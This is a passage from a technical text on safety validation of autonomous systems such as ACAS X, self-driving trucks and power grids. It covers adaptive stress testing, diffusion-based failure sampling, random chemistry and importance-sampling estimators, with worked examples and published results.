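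The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not read or set its internal state. They therefore let the agent choose seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the agent could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

One search for failures in ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each. In 18 of the encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, Monte Carlo testing found none. Several of the near collisions resulted from timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in one encounter the aircraft crossed in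 altitude during that delay. A pilot whom ACAS X had told to climb then started climbing from below the other aircraft.

With three aircraft, the agent found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same vertical rate to follow, because they coordinated in pairs and each received conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew of this flaw and was working on it. It is encouraging that the search rediscovered it without any information about the system's logic.

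Most of the other cases involved very unusual flying. Some were even less likely than the model implied, because the model left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. The search ranks failures by $p$, so any error in $p$ carries over into the ranking.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It also used a neural network in place of Lee and colleagues' tree search, which found more likely failures with less effort than the tree search had.

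### Diffusion-based failure sampling

An agent that looks for the most likely failure tends to return variations of one failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead aims to sample every kind of failure in proportion to its likelihood. The method uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the software adds random noise to each example until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. It can then turn pure noise into new examples.

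Each example here is a whole sequence of disturbances, labelled with its robustness score, so the evaluator can ask the model for a sequence with a particular score. The procedure is a loop:

1. Draw sequences from the base distribution, simulate them and train the model on the results.
2. Set a threshold so that the least safe 30% to 50% of the sequences score below it.
3. Ask the model for new sequences that score between this threshold and failure, and simulate those too.
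4. Lower the threshold in the same way, retrain on the less safe sequences collected so far, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The loop does not correct the proportions if the model drifts towards one kind of failure, so Delecki and colleagues checked them against failures found by brute force. The hardest case was a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. Collecting 1,000 brute-force failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Each search method was then limited to 100,000 simulations. The table shows how often each method's runs failed after training, and its coverage, which is the share of brute-force failures that had a generated failure close by. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the samples closest to failure.

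| Test | Method | Runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |

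Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often but missed nearly all the ways it can fail, a problem called mode collapse. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a related weakness in the cross-entropy method. In one driving scenario, the method produced too many failures of a rare kind and too few of the more common kinds on either side of it. The diffusion model's samples caused collisions in up to 21.34% of runs.

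Coverage is a good measure of variety, but an evaluator can calculate it only after finding many failures by brute force, which is infeasible for a controller that almost never fails.

### Testing a commercial truck

Most of these tests used simple controllers written for research. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues, working with the company Torc Robotics, reported the first use of both methods on a commercial trucking planner. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The search could change only the position at which the truck perceived the nearest vehicle.

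| | Monte Carlo testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of a collision run | none | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical closing speed at impact | none | 12.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| Total computing time | 26 hours | 14 hours | 17 hours |

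(The closing speeds are square roots of the average squared speeds that Warner and colleagues report.)

Adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling both found collisions that random testing had missed, and they needed fewer simulations even with training included. Adaptive stress testing cost much less, at about 2 cents of computing per collision compared with 52 cents for diffusion sampling. But its collisions were less varied and required far less likely errors. The average log probability densities for the two methods differ by about 1,380, which is a factor of roughly $10^{600}$ in density. The exact factor means little because the totals also depend on how long each run lasted, but diffusion sampling clearly found the likelier collisions.

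Its 3.1% looks poor compared with the 67% for the lunar lander. A probable reason is that the model trained on only two rounds of 500 simulations, whereas Delecki and colleagues allowed 100,000.

The reward settings explain part of adaptive stress testing's result. When Warner and colleagues set the penalty for a run without a collision at 500, 45% of runs ended in collision, with an average log-probability of −2,465. At 10,000, the share rose to 96% and the log-probability fell to −5,360, though the relationship was uneven in between. A large penalty trains the agent to cause a crash even if that makes the run very unlikely. The agent also introduced errors that made a run less likely without helping to cause the crash. A cut-in collision required errors that shifted the other vehicle to the left, but the agent first shifted it to the right.

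To find what the collisions had in common, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which reduces many similar sequences to a few typical patterns. The sideways errors were nearly the same in every collision, while the errors along the road varied more and fell into three groups. Feeding each group's typical pattern back into the simulator caused a collision in every scenario the researchers tried. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 200 runs with the cut-in moved 5 metres closer or further away. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one exact distance, which makes it more worth fixing.

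### Why 94.6% is not a crash rate

The agent and the diffusion model deliberately choose harmful errors, so their collision rates in the table measure how well they search, not how often the controller would fail on the road. Turning those results into a failure rate would require importance weights, which the next section covers. Only the Monte Carlo runs sample errors at random. None of those 2,000 runs ended in a collision, so the zero-failure bound puts the collision rate below 0.15%. That bound holds only for this cut-in and these assumed errors, so it is not a failure rate on the road either.

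Warner and colleagues did not measure the errors of a real sensor. They assumed a bell curve centred on the true position, with these standard deviations in metres:

$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

Here $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ is the distance to the side. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres. These errors are large enough that a standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of its Monte Carlo runs, so the commercial planner's clean record is an achievement.

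The researchers describe the noise model as an upper bound. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification would make errors no larger than the model's, so the truck should be at least as safe with that sensor. This argument accounts for the size of the errors but not for how long they persist. The model draws a fresh error at every step, and fresh errors mostly cancel out. The chance that 50 of them average more than one standard deviation to the left is less than one in a trillion. If a misaligned sensor repeats the same error at every step, the chance is 16%, although the individual errors are no larger. Since the collisions depended on a leftward bias, they could be far more common with a real sensor than the model implies.

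### Which collisions could the truck have avoided?

Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions, and ten more runs came within 1.5 seconds of one. Warner and colleagues sorted the collisions by the braking that the truck would have needed. If it is closing on a vehicle at speed $v$ with a gap $d$, it needs a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The researchers took 7 metres per second squared as the truck's maximum deceleration. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, a gap of 20 metres requires a deceleration of 3.6, which the truck can manage, but a gap of 8 metres requires 9, which it can't. By this test, four of the nine collisions were unavoidable and five were planner failures.

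The five planner failures are the more useful finding because the truck had enough braking power but didn't use it in time. It was acting on false positions, so a more cautious planner or a better sensor might fix the problem.

The label "unavoidable" is less well supported. The required braking grows without limit as the gap closes, so a truck that never brakes will exceed any threshold just before it hits a vehicle ahead. On average, the truck exceeded the threshold used here only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact. Gentler braking at that earlier point might have prevented some of the four crashes. A stricter test would check whether any controller with accurate information could have avoided the crash if it had acted several seconds earlier.

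Another approach is to rule out scenarios that no controller could handle. Song and colleagues describe CCTest, which uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest scenarios that a car could still handle, and then tests the controller on them. Practitioners at the car maker valued this highly because differences between systems show up most clearly near the limit of what is possible.

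### DiffTilt and the cost of simulations

Each run of a detailed simulator can be expensive, so some methods do most of their searching in a cheaper learned model. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, first train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the behaviour that followed. A second network learns a score $S$ that should be higher for runs closer to failure. DiffTilt then samples from a tilted distribution:

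$$p_\beta(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\beta S(z)}$$

Here $z$ is an input together with the predicted behaviour, and a larger $\beta$ pushes harder towards failure. Only the chosen candidate goes to the real simulator, and its result improves the score for the next round. If every failure scores at least $m$ higher than every safe run, the share of failures among the samples is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-\beta m}}$$

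where $q$ is their share before tilting. With $q$ at one in 10,000, a $\beta m$ of 5 raises the share to at least 1.5%, and a $\beta m$ of 10 raises it to at least 69%. If the score can't tell failures from safe runs, tilting achieves nothing.

The experiments show both outcomes. Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, an established search method, running each ten times per test. On a requirement that five cars in a line keep their distance, both succeeded every time, but DiffTilt needed 10 to 18 simulations on average and FReaK about 110. With a tractor-trailer, DiffTilt succeeded in all 60 runs across six layouts, while FReaK succeeded only once in ten on two of them. ("Failure" there meant reaching a parking position that the test declared off limits.)

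On three of the ten requirements for an automatic gearbox, however, FReaK always succeeded and DiffTilt never did. Two of these concerned gear changes. Because a gearbox is either in a gear or not, many different inputs receive the same score, so the search has no slope to follow. Protection relays on a grid could cause the same difficulty, since they have either tripped or not.

The simulation counts also exclude the 4,000 recorded runs used to train DiffTilt's diffusion model for each system. FReaK's averages for all six car-following requirements add up to about 350 simulations. If each training run counts the same as a test run, DiffTilt needs fewer runs in total than FReaK only when the evaluator has many more requirements to test on the same system.

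Errors in the diffusion model can make an implausible scenario look likely, and Khandait and colleagues warn that stronger tilting may magnify such errors. The errors can't create a false failure, because the simulator checks every candidate.

### Small sets of outages that start a cascade

On a power grid, the disturbance is often a set of lines that fail together, and there is no obvious way to adjust such a set gradually. *Random chemistry*, a method engineers adapted from genetics research, starts with far more outages than needed and removes most of them. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) applies it to a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers.

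The algorithm picks 80 of these at random and simulates losing them all at once. Eighty components form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, so the set usually includes a combination that causes a large blackout, which the researchers defined as the loss of at least 5% of demand. The algorithm then tries random halves of the set until it finds 40 outages that still cause a large blackout. It continues in the same way to 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 attempts fail at any stage, it starts again. Finally, it tests the pairs within the last five, then the triples and so on, and stops at the first combination that causes a large blackout.

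Halving works because a random half of 80 outages keeps both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time, so a few attempts are usually enough. Each success took about 47 simulations, including those in failed attempts. The grid has about 4.2 million pairs, of which 540 are dangerous, so testing pairs at random would take nearly 7,800 simulations per success. An exhaustive check confirmed that random chemistry found all 540. It also found 38,212 dangerous triples that contained no dangerous pair. At about 0.4 seconds per simulation, testing all 4 billion triples would take around 50 years.

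The researchers could also estimate how many triples they had missed, which few other search methods allow. A search finds repeats more often as fewer new combinations remain. From the rate of repeats, they estimated that there were about 64,000 such triples in total, of which the search had found roughly 60%.

Rezaei and colleagues then multiplied the size of each blackout by the probability of its outages to get an average loss of about 50 kilowatts. After a million simulations, the 95% interval was 50.1 to 50.4, compared with 44.5 to 62.8 for Monte Carlo testing. Halving the outage probabilities of three lines cut the risk by 33%, so a grid operator could start with those lines.

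The narrow interval covers only sampling error. The researchers had no outage rates for the Polish lines, so they drew rates at random from a realistic range, and a different draw could pick out different lines. They also treated outages as independent, which leaves out storms and shared towers. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) later applied the method to lines that tend to fail together. The simulator in the original study tracked overloads but not voltage collapse or hidden relay faults, so a search using it could not have found the cascade in Spain.

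The dangerous sets also depend on how the grid is running. On a smaller test grid, the risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70% of normal demand, because the cheapest power at that level came from distant plants over heavily loaded lines. An evaluator who searched only at peak demand would have missed the demand level where the risk was highest.

### Ranking the results and testing again after a fix

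A search can produce thousands of failures, and the number depends mostly on how long the search runs. The evaluator should first group failures that share a mechanism, as Warner and colleagues did with their error patterns, and then examine the most likely avoidable case in each group. The likelihoods are useful for ranking failures but are not probabilities. In the ACAS X study, one near collision had a density of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ and another had a density of $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$. Lee and colleagues still considered the first very rare in practice, because it required an aircraft to be turning and climbing steeply at the same time.

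After engineers fix a failure, the evaluator should rerun the scenarios that exposed it to check whether the fix works, and search the new version from scratch for any problems the fix has created. Lee and colleagues built a variant of the search for this purpose. It runs two versions side by side and rewards the agent when one fails and the other doesn't. Both simulations use the same seeds, so the versions face the same disturbances until their behaviour diverges.

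They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was to replace. From 2,700 starting positions, the agent found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision, and 39 on which only TCAS did. This agreed with large Monte Carlo studies, which had already shown that ACAS X reduces the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The search was valuable because it revealed a drawback of ACAS X that neither system's average would have shown. ACAS X warns pilots later to avoid needless alerts, and in some encounters with fast-climbing aircraft the later warning left too little time.

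### When a search finds nothing

The agent found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they don't know whether near collisions were impossible in those encounters or the agent missed them. Formal verification can settle this by proving that a failure is impossible, but the proof applies only to a mathematical model of the system, and the calculation becomes unmanageable for large systems.

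Several experiments show how easily a search can miss failures that exist. The cross-entropy method never made the lunar lander miss its pad, although diffusion sampling did in two runs out of three. On one gearbox requirement, DiffTilt found no failure in any run, while FReaK found one every time, in about five simulations. Changing a single training setting can also make a search miss failures. When Warner and colleagues raised the agent's learning rate, which controls how fast it adjusts, from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of trucks that crashed fell from 96% to 3%, even though the truck was equally dangerous in both cases.

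Monte Carlo runs without a failure provide a bound on the failure rate, but search runs without one don't, however many there are, because a search doesn't draw its scenarios at random. How much an unsuccessful search should reassure an evaluator depends on its chance of finding a failure that exists. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% probability that a controller has a certain kind of fault. If the search finds such faults 90% of the time when they exist, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, the probability is still 47%.

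An evaluator can estimate how likely a search is to find a fault by planting faults in a copy of the controller, or by using old versions with known faults, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate applies only to faults like the ones used in this test. However long it runs, a search will miss failures caused by voltage if the simulator leaves voltage out. If the search can change only the perceived position of one vehicle, it will miss failures with other causes.

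## Estimating failure probability by importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate from a biased sample, such as the truck runs from adaptive stress testing, an evaluator must know how much more often each scenario came up than it would in use. Importance sampling draws scenarios from a proposal distribution that favours failures, then corrects for this bias by reweighting the results to recover the true frequency of failures.

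### What random testing costs

Let $\mu$ be the failure probability, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the controller fails in scenario $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Monte Carlo testing estimates $\mu$ by averaging $I(x)$ over $n$ scenarios from the base distribution. Each $I(x)$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the average has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $\mu$ gives the relative error:

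$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}$$

The product $n\mu$ is the expected number of failures, so safe runs add almost nothing to the precision.

### The estimator and its weights

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the base distribution and $q(x)$ the density of the proposal. The evaluator draws $n$ scenarios from $q$, runs the controller in each, and calculates

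$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the proposal makes a certain swerve 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because $q$ cancels:

$$E_q[I(x)\,w(x)] = \int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \mu$$

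The cancellation requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever the controller can fail. If the proposal never generates some kind of failure, the estimate omits that failure's probability, and reweighting the samples cannot correct this.

The relative error is now

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{E_q[I(x)\,w(x)^2]}{\mu^2} - 1}$$

and it is small when the failures all have similar weights. The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures, $q^*(x) = I(x)\,p(x)/\mu$. Every draw from it fails and has a weight of exactly $\mu$, so the estimate has zero variance and a single run would give the right answer. Unfortunately the formula for $q^*$ contains $\mu$, the number the evaluator is trying to find. Collecting examples of failures isn't enough either. Failures found by brute force are draws from $q^*$, but without its density the evaluator can't calculate their weights. In practice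 the ideal proposal serves as a target to approximate.

### A worked example

Suppose a controller faces a single disturbance drawn from a standard normal distribution and fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 5. The failure probability $\mu$ is about $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. Estimating $\mu$ to a relative error of 10% by Monte Carlo testing takes $1/(0.1^2\mu)$, or about 350 million, runs.

Now take a normal proposal centred at 5 with the same standard deviation. Half of its draws cause a failure. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

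$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5 - 5x}$$

A failure at exactly 5 has a weight of $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, and one at 6 has a weight of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The average of $I(x)\,w(x)^2$ is $e^{25}\,\Phi(-10)$, where $\Phi(-10)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −10. Dividing by $\mu^2$ gives 6.7, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes $(6.7-1)/0.1^2$, or about 570 runs.

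The same calculation for other centres shows how much depends on the choice of proposal.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monte Carlo) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 7 | 98% | 4,000 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 120 million |

The proposal centred at 10 is hardly better than testing at random, even though it makes nearly every run fail. Most real failures have disturbances just above 5, and this proposal almost never generates those. When it does, their weights are near 1, far larger than the others. A set of 1,000 draws would usually include none of these failures and give an estimate thousands of times too low. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a very rare set of draws would include one and give an estimate far too high.

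The coverage condition can also hold on paper and fail in practice. If the controller failed below −5 as well, a normal proposal centred at 5 would in principle reach those failures, but 570 runs would never include one, and the answer would be half the true value. (Detecting missed failure modes is a later topic.)

### How the cross-entropy method fits a proposal

In the example we knew where the failures were. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal when the evaluator doesn't. It picks from a family of distributions $q_\theta$, such as normal distributions with different centres, the member closest to the ideal proposal. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average difference in log density between the two. Random draws contain almost no failures to fit, so the method approaches them in rounds. With a safety score $f(x)$ that is lower in more dangerous scenarios,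 and failure below $\gamma$, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw scenarios from the current proposal (at first, the base distribution) and simulate them.
2. Set a temporary threshold $\gamma_k$ so that a fixed share of the scenarios, usually between 1% and 20%, score below it. If that would put it past the real threshold $\gamma$, use $\gamma$.
3. Give each scenario below the threshold its weight $p(x)/q_{\theta_k}(x)$.
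4. Choose the new parameters that make those weighted scenarios most likely:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i:\,f(x_i)\le\gamma_k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q_{\theta_k}(x_i)}\,\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

After the temporary threshold reaches the real one, the evaluator draws a fresh sample from the final proposal and calculates $\hat\mu$ from it.

For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, step 4 moves the centre to the weighted average of the selected scenarios. In the worked example, with a share of 10% and enough runs to ignore sampling noise, the centre moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.2. That last proposal also needs about 570 runs. Without the weights in step 3, each round would move the centre too far toward the most extreme scenarios.

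### Cut-ins in Ann Arbor

The first results for cars came from *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016), which reported that importance sampling made evaluation 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. In each simulated run, a slower car cut in ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The researchers described each cut-in by the slower car's speed, the gap and the time to collision, and fitted the distributions of these variables to recorded driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings contained about 400,000 lane changes, and in about 174,000 of them the car behind was closing on the one that cut in.

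The method mostly shortened the gap when fitting proposals for conflicts, which the researchers defined by distance. For crashes, it mostly shortened the time to collision, which triggered the emergency braking.

The speed-up compares miles driven in the simulated tests with miles of ordinary driving. For conflicts, the tests took 16.4 miles and ordinary driving would have taken 45,300, a factor of about 2,770. Importance sampling reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 170 comes from leaving out the driving between cut-ins, since the recorded cars met a cut-in with a closing gap only every 7.64 miles. Monte Carlo testing of cut-ins alone would also have avoided those miles. The count of 364 excludes the runs used to fit the proposal, which took ten rounds of 100, apparently for each of three speed ranges. Counting even 1,000 of those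 runs reduces the factor of 16 to about four.

The reported speed-up factor was 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries. Rarer events give larger factors because the number of tests Monte Carlo needs grows in proportion to $1/\mu$, while the number needed with a good proposal hardly grows. If the controller in the worked example failed above 3 instead of 5, the best proposal would reduce the number of tests by a factor of about 220 instead of 600,000. A large speed-up may therefore reflect the rarity of the failure more than the quality of the method.

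Zhao and colleagues checked their estimates against Monte Carlo runs of the same model, and the results converged. Both methods omit anything missing from that model. The car changing lanes kept a constant speed, there was no other traffic, and the researchers warned that their braking model might not represent a production system well. They also treated the gap and the time to collision as independent at a given speed. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) acknowledged that this assumption had limited where the method could be used, and replaced the separate distributions with a mixture of joint normal distributions.

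### A complete driving system on a simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to two complete driving systems, from sensor input to steering. One used lidar and the other mainly a camera. Each drove about 2 kilometres of a simulated Interstate 80 in California among five other cars, which were controlled by a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The base distribution covered these cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 of the network's parameters, so their driving style varied between runs. The dangerous event was defined as a very short time to collision rather than a crash.

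The learned proposal distribution boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as Monte Carlo testing in the same simulator. Monte Carlo testing is a much stricter baseline than ordinary driving, which partly explains why these gains are smaller than the factors in the thousands given earlier. The table gives the estimates for the lidar system in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

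| Method | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.15 s | Below 0.19 s | Below 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |

With equal numbers of runs, importance sampling was more precise for the rarest events and no better for the most common. But fitting the proposal took another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If the researchers had spent all 600,000 runs on Monte Carlo testing, the standard error in the first column would have been about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling did better on the camera system because the proposal took only 20,000 runs to fit.

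The estimates also tend to be low. Three of the four in the table fall below the long Monte Carlo run, and all four for the camera system fall below their Monte Carlo values. For each system the largest gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The four thresholds share the same runs, so this could still be chance. Missing a few important scenarios with large weights, as with the proposal centred at 10, would also produce low estimates.

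### Why the weights become unstable

Every variable that the proposal changes adds variation to the weights, even if it has no effect on the failure. Suppose the worked example had 99 more standard normal disturbances that don't affect the controller. A perfect proposal would not change their distributions, but one fitted to a limited sample will shift each mean slightly by chance. A shift of $\delta$ in one mean multiplies the average of $I(x)\,w(x)^2$ by $e^{\delta^2}$, so the same shift in all 99 multiplies it by $e^{99\delta^2}$. The evaluator then needs about 1,700 runs instead of 570 if each shift is 0.1, and about 5 million if each is 0.3.

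Shifts of 0.3 arise easily, because the centre of a sample of 11 failures has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.3, in every direction. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore limited the shift in each network parameter's average under their proposal to at most 0.01. This kept the weights stable and the cars' behaviour realistic, but limited how far the proposal could favour failures.

Long simulations cause the same trouble, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose that a nearby driver brakes hard in 1% of steps and that the proposal raises this to 10%. A step with braking multiplies the weight by 0.1, and a step without it multiplies the weight by 1.1. Over one step this is harmless, since the average squared ratio is 1.09. Over 300 steps, or half a minute at ten steps a second, it is $1.09^{300}$, more than $10^{11}$. A handful of runs would then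 determine the whole estimate. (Splitting, which the next section covers, needs no such ratios.)

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, measured the cross-entropy method's error by comparing its estimates with large Monte Carlo runs for three simulated systems. They also tried a variant that uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple bell curve and back. The variant fits the proposal in the space where the distribution is a bell curve.

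| System | Variables | Usual method | With the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 92% too low | 46% too high |
| Drifting racing car | 8 | 96% too low | 4% too low |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 12 | almost 100% too low | 61% too low |

The usual method was badly wrong even with three variables, so dimension can't be the only cause. Each system had two separate failure regions, and the simple proposal put many of its samples in the improbable space between them. Repeating the runs may not reveal this error, because the estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. Across 100 trials with the racing car, the usual method's error averaged 96%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

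The flow helped a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that it saves simulations overall. Failures occurred in 0.4% to 0.7% of runs, so they were not very rare, and training the flow for the F-16 took a million simulations. Counting the roughly 4,300 failures in a million runs would have given a relative error of about 1.5%. The researchers argue that the flow is worth training because an evaluator can reuse it when the definition of failure changes.

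### Several centres at once

If failures lie in separate regions, the proposal can have a peak for each. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) introduced Deep Importance Sampling, which uses a neural network to place the peaks. The researchers train the network on earlier runs to distinguish dangerous scenarios from safe ones. They choose a type of network whose boundary consists of flat pieces, so an optimisation program can find the most probable scenario on the dangerous side. They then exclude the region around that scenario and search for the next one. The proposal is a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each scenario found.

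In the first test, a simple controller drove a car while another car cut in ahead and a third followed close behind. Each run lasted nine seconds. To reach a relative error of 20%, Deep Importance Sampling took 178,832 runs and Monte Carlo testing took 431,210, only 2.4 times as many. The two estimates agreed to within about 1%.

The gains were larger for a traffic-sign classifier tested on 32-by-32-pixel images with random noise added to every pixel. The reported factor was 43 for a relative error of 10%, and it rose to 659 with weaker noise, which made errors rarer. For the rarest errors, the researchers used a formula to calculate how many Monte Carlo runs would be needed, because doing the runs would have taken too long. The factor of 43 is based on a figure of 18.2 million Monte Carlo runs, which also matches the formula for an error rate of 5.5 per million. At that rate, a million runs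 would contain only five or six errors to check the estimate against.

The factors leave out the preparation. Finding the first 100 centres for the classifier took 72 hours, and the researchers stopped there although they knew that there were far more. The classifier is also only one component. An error rate under pixel noise doesn't tell an evaluator how often a car will misread a sign and then do something dangerous. (A more cautious version of the method gives an upper bound instead of an estimate, and a later section discusses such bounds.)

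### Dense reinforcement learning

During most of a half-minute drive, there is no opportunity for a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this fact to handle long simulations in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The surrounding cars drive normally until a situation becomes critical, when a trained neural network raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre. At every other step the proposal equals the base distribution, so the ratio is 1 and does not change the weight. In the braking example, changing 5 steps instead of 300 lowers the average squared weight from more than $10^{11}$ to $1.09^5$, or about 1.5.

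The network has to learn when to favour each manoeuvre. To get round the curse of rarity, dense reinforcement learning removes uneventful moments from its training data. In an example from Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the method keeps the moment when another driver runs a red light and discards the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected.

The team tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. Augmented reality surrounded it with simulated traffic, so a virtual car could cut in dangerously without putting anyone at risk. Liu, the senior researcher, reports in a poster that the gain in efficiency over testing in naturalistic traffic is $10^3$ to $10^5$ times.

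This is far more than O'Kelly and colleagues achieved, probably in part because their proposal chose each driver's style at the start of a run and could not make a driver swerve at the worst moment. The two figures concern different events and different controllers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Feng and colleagues say their method speeds up testing without biasing the estimate. This is true relative to their model of human driving, provided that dangerous manoeuvres occur at moments the method treats as critical. If a crash begins with a harmless-looking lane change ten seconds earlier, the surrounding cars will make that change no more often than in normal traffic, and the method will find the crash no faster than random testing. Virtual traffic also provides little evidence about errors in real cameras and lidar.

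### Checking the samplers against a known answer

Most of these studies had to compare one estimate with another. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, created a test with a known answer. They took 44 reconstructed rear-end crashes, replaced the following driver with a model, and varied how long the driver looked away from the road and how hard the driver braked, in 1,005 combinations per crash. Running each combination with and without a prototype emergency-braking system took 88,440 simulations. Across the complete set, the system avoided 84.5% of the crashes and cut the average impact speed from 26.3 to 3.0 kilometres per hour.

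The researchers then tested how closely each sampling method matched those results using only some of the simulations, and repeated every experiment 200 times. One importance sampler used a fixed proposal that favoured severe crashes. Active sampling instead trained a model on the results so far, predicted the outcomes of the remaining scenarios, and updated the sampling probabilities after every batch. Active sampling was more accurate in the basic comparison, except in small samples.

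Active sampling lost most of its advantage over the fixed proposal when the researchers took either of two simple measures. The first was to sample each of the 44 crashes separately so that all of them counted equally. The second was to skip any simulation whose result they could infer. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds avoids a crash, a driver who looks away for one second and brakes equally hard will avoid it too. After 6,000 simulations, this rule had reduced the error of active sampling by 32% to 89%, depending on the quantity estimated. An evaluator who understands the scenario may therefore not need a sophisticated sampler.

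The study shows how to compare methods fairly, but it didn't test them on rare failures, since 38.5% of the simulations without the braking system ended in a crash. The rule for skipping simulations also requires danger to rise steadily with each variable. That is reasonable for glances and braking in a rear-end crash, but it may not hold for a controller that switches between modes, or for a power grid where a larger disturbance trips a relay that protects the rest of the grid.

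### Thousands of possible overloads

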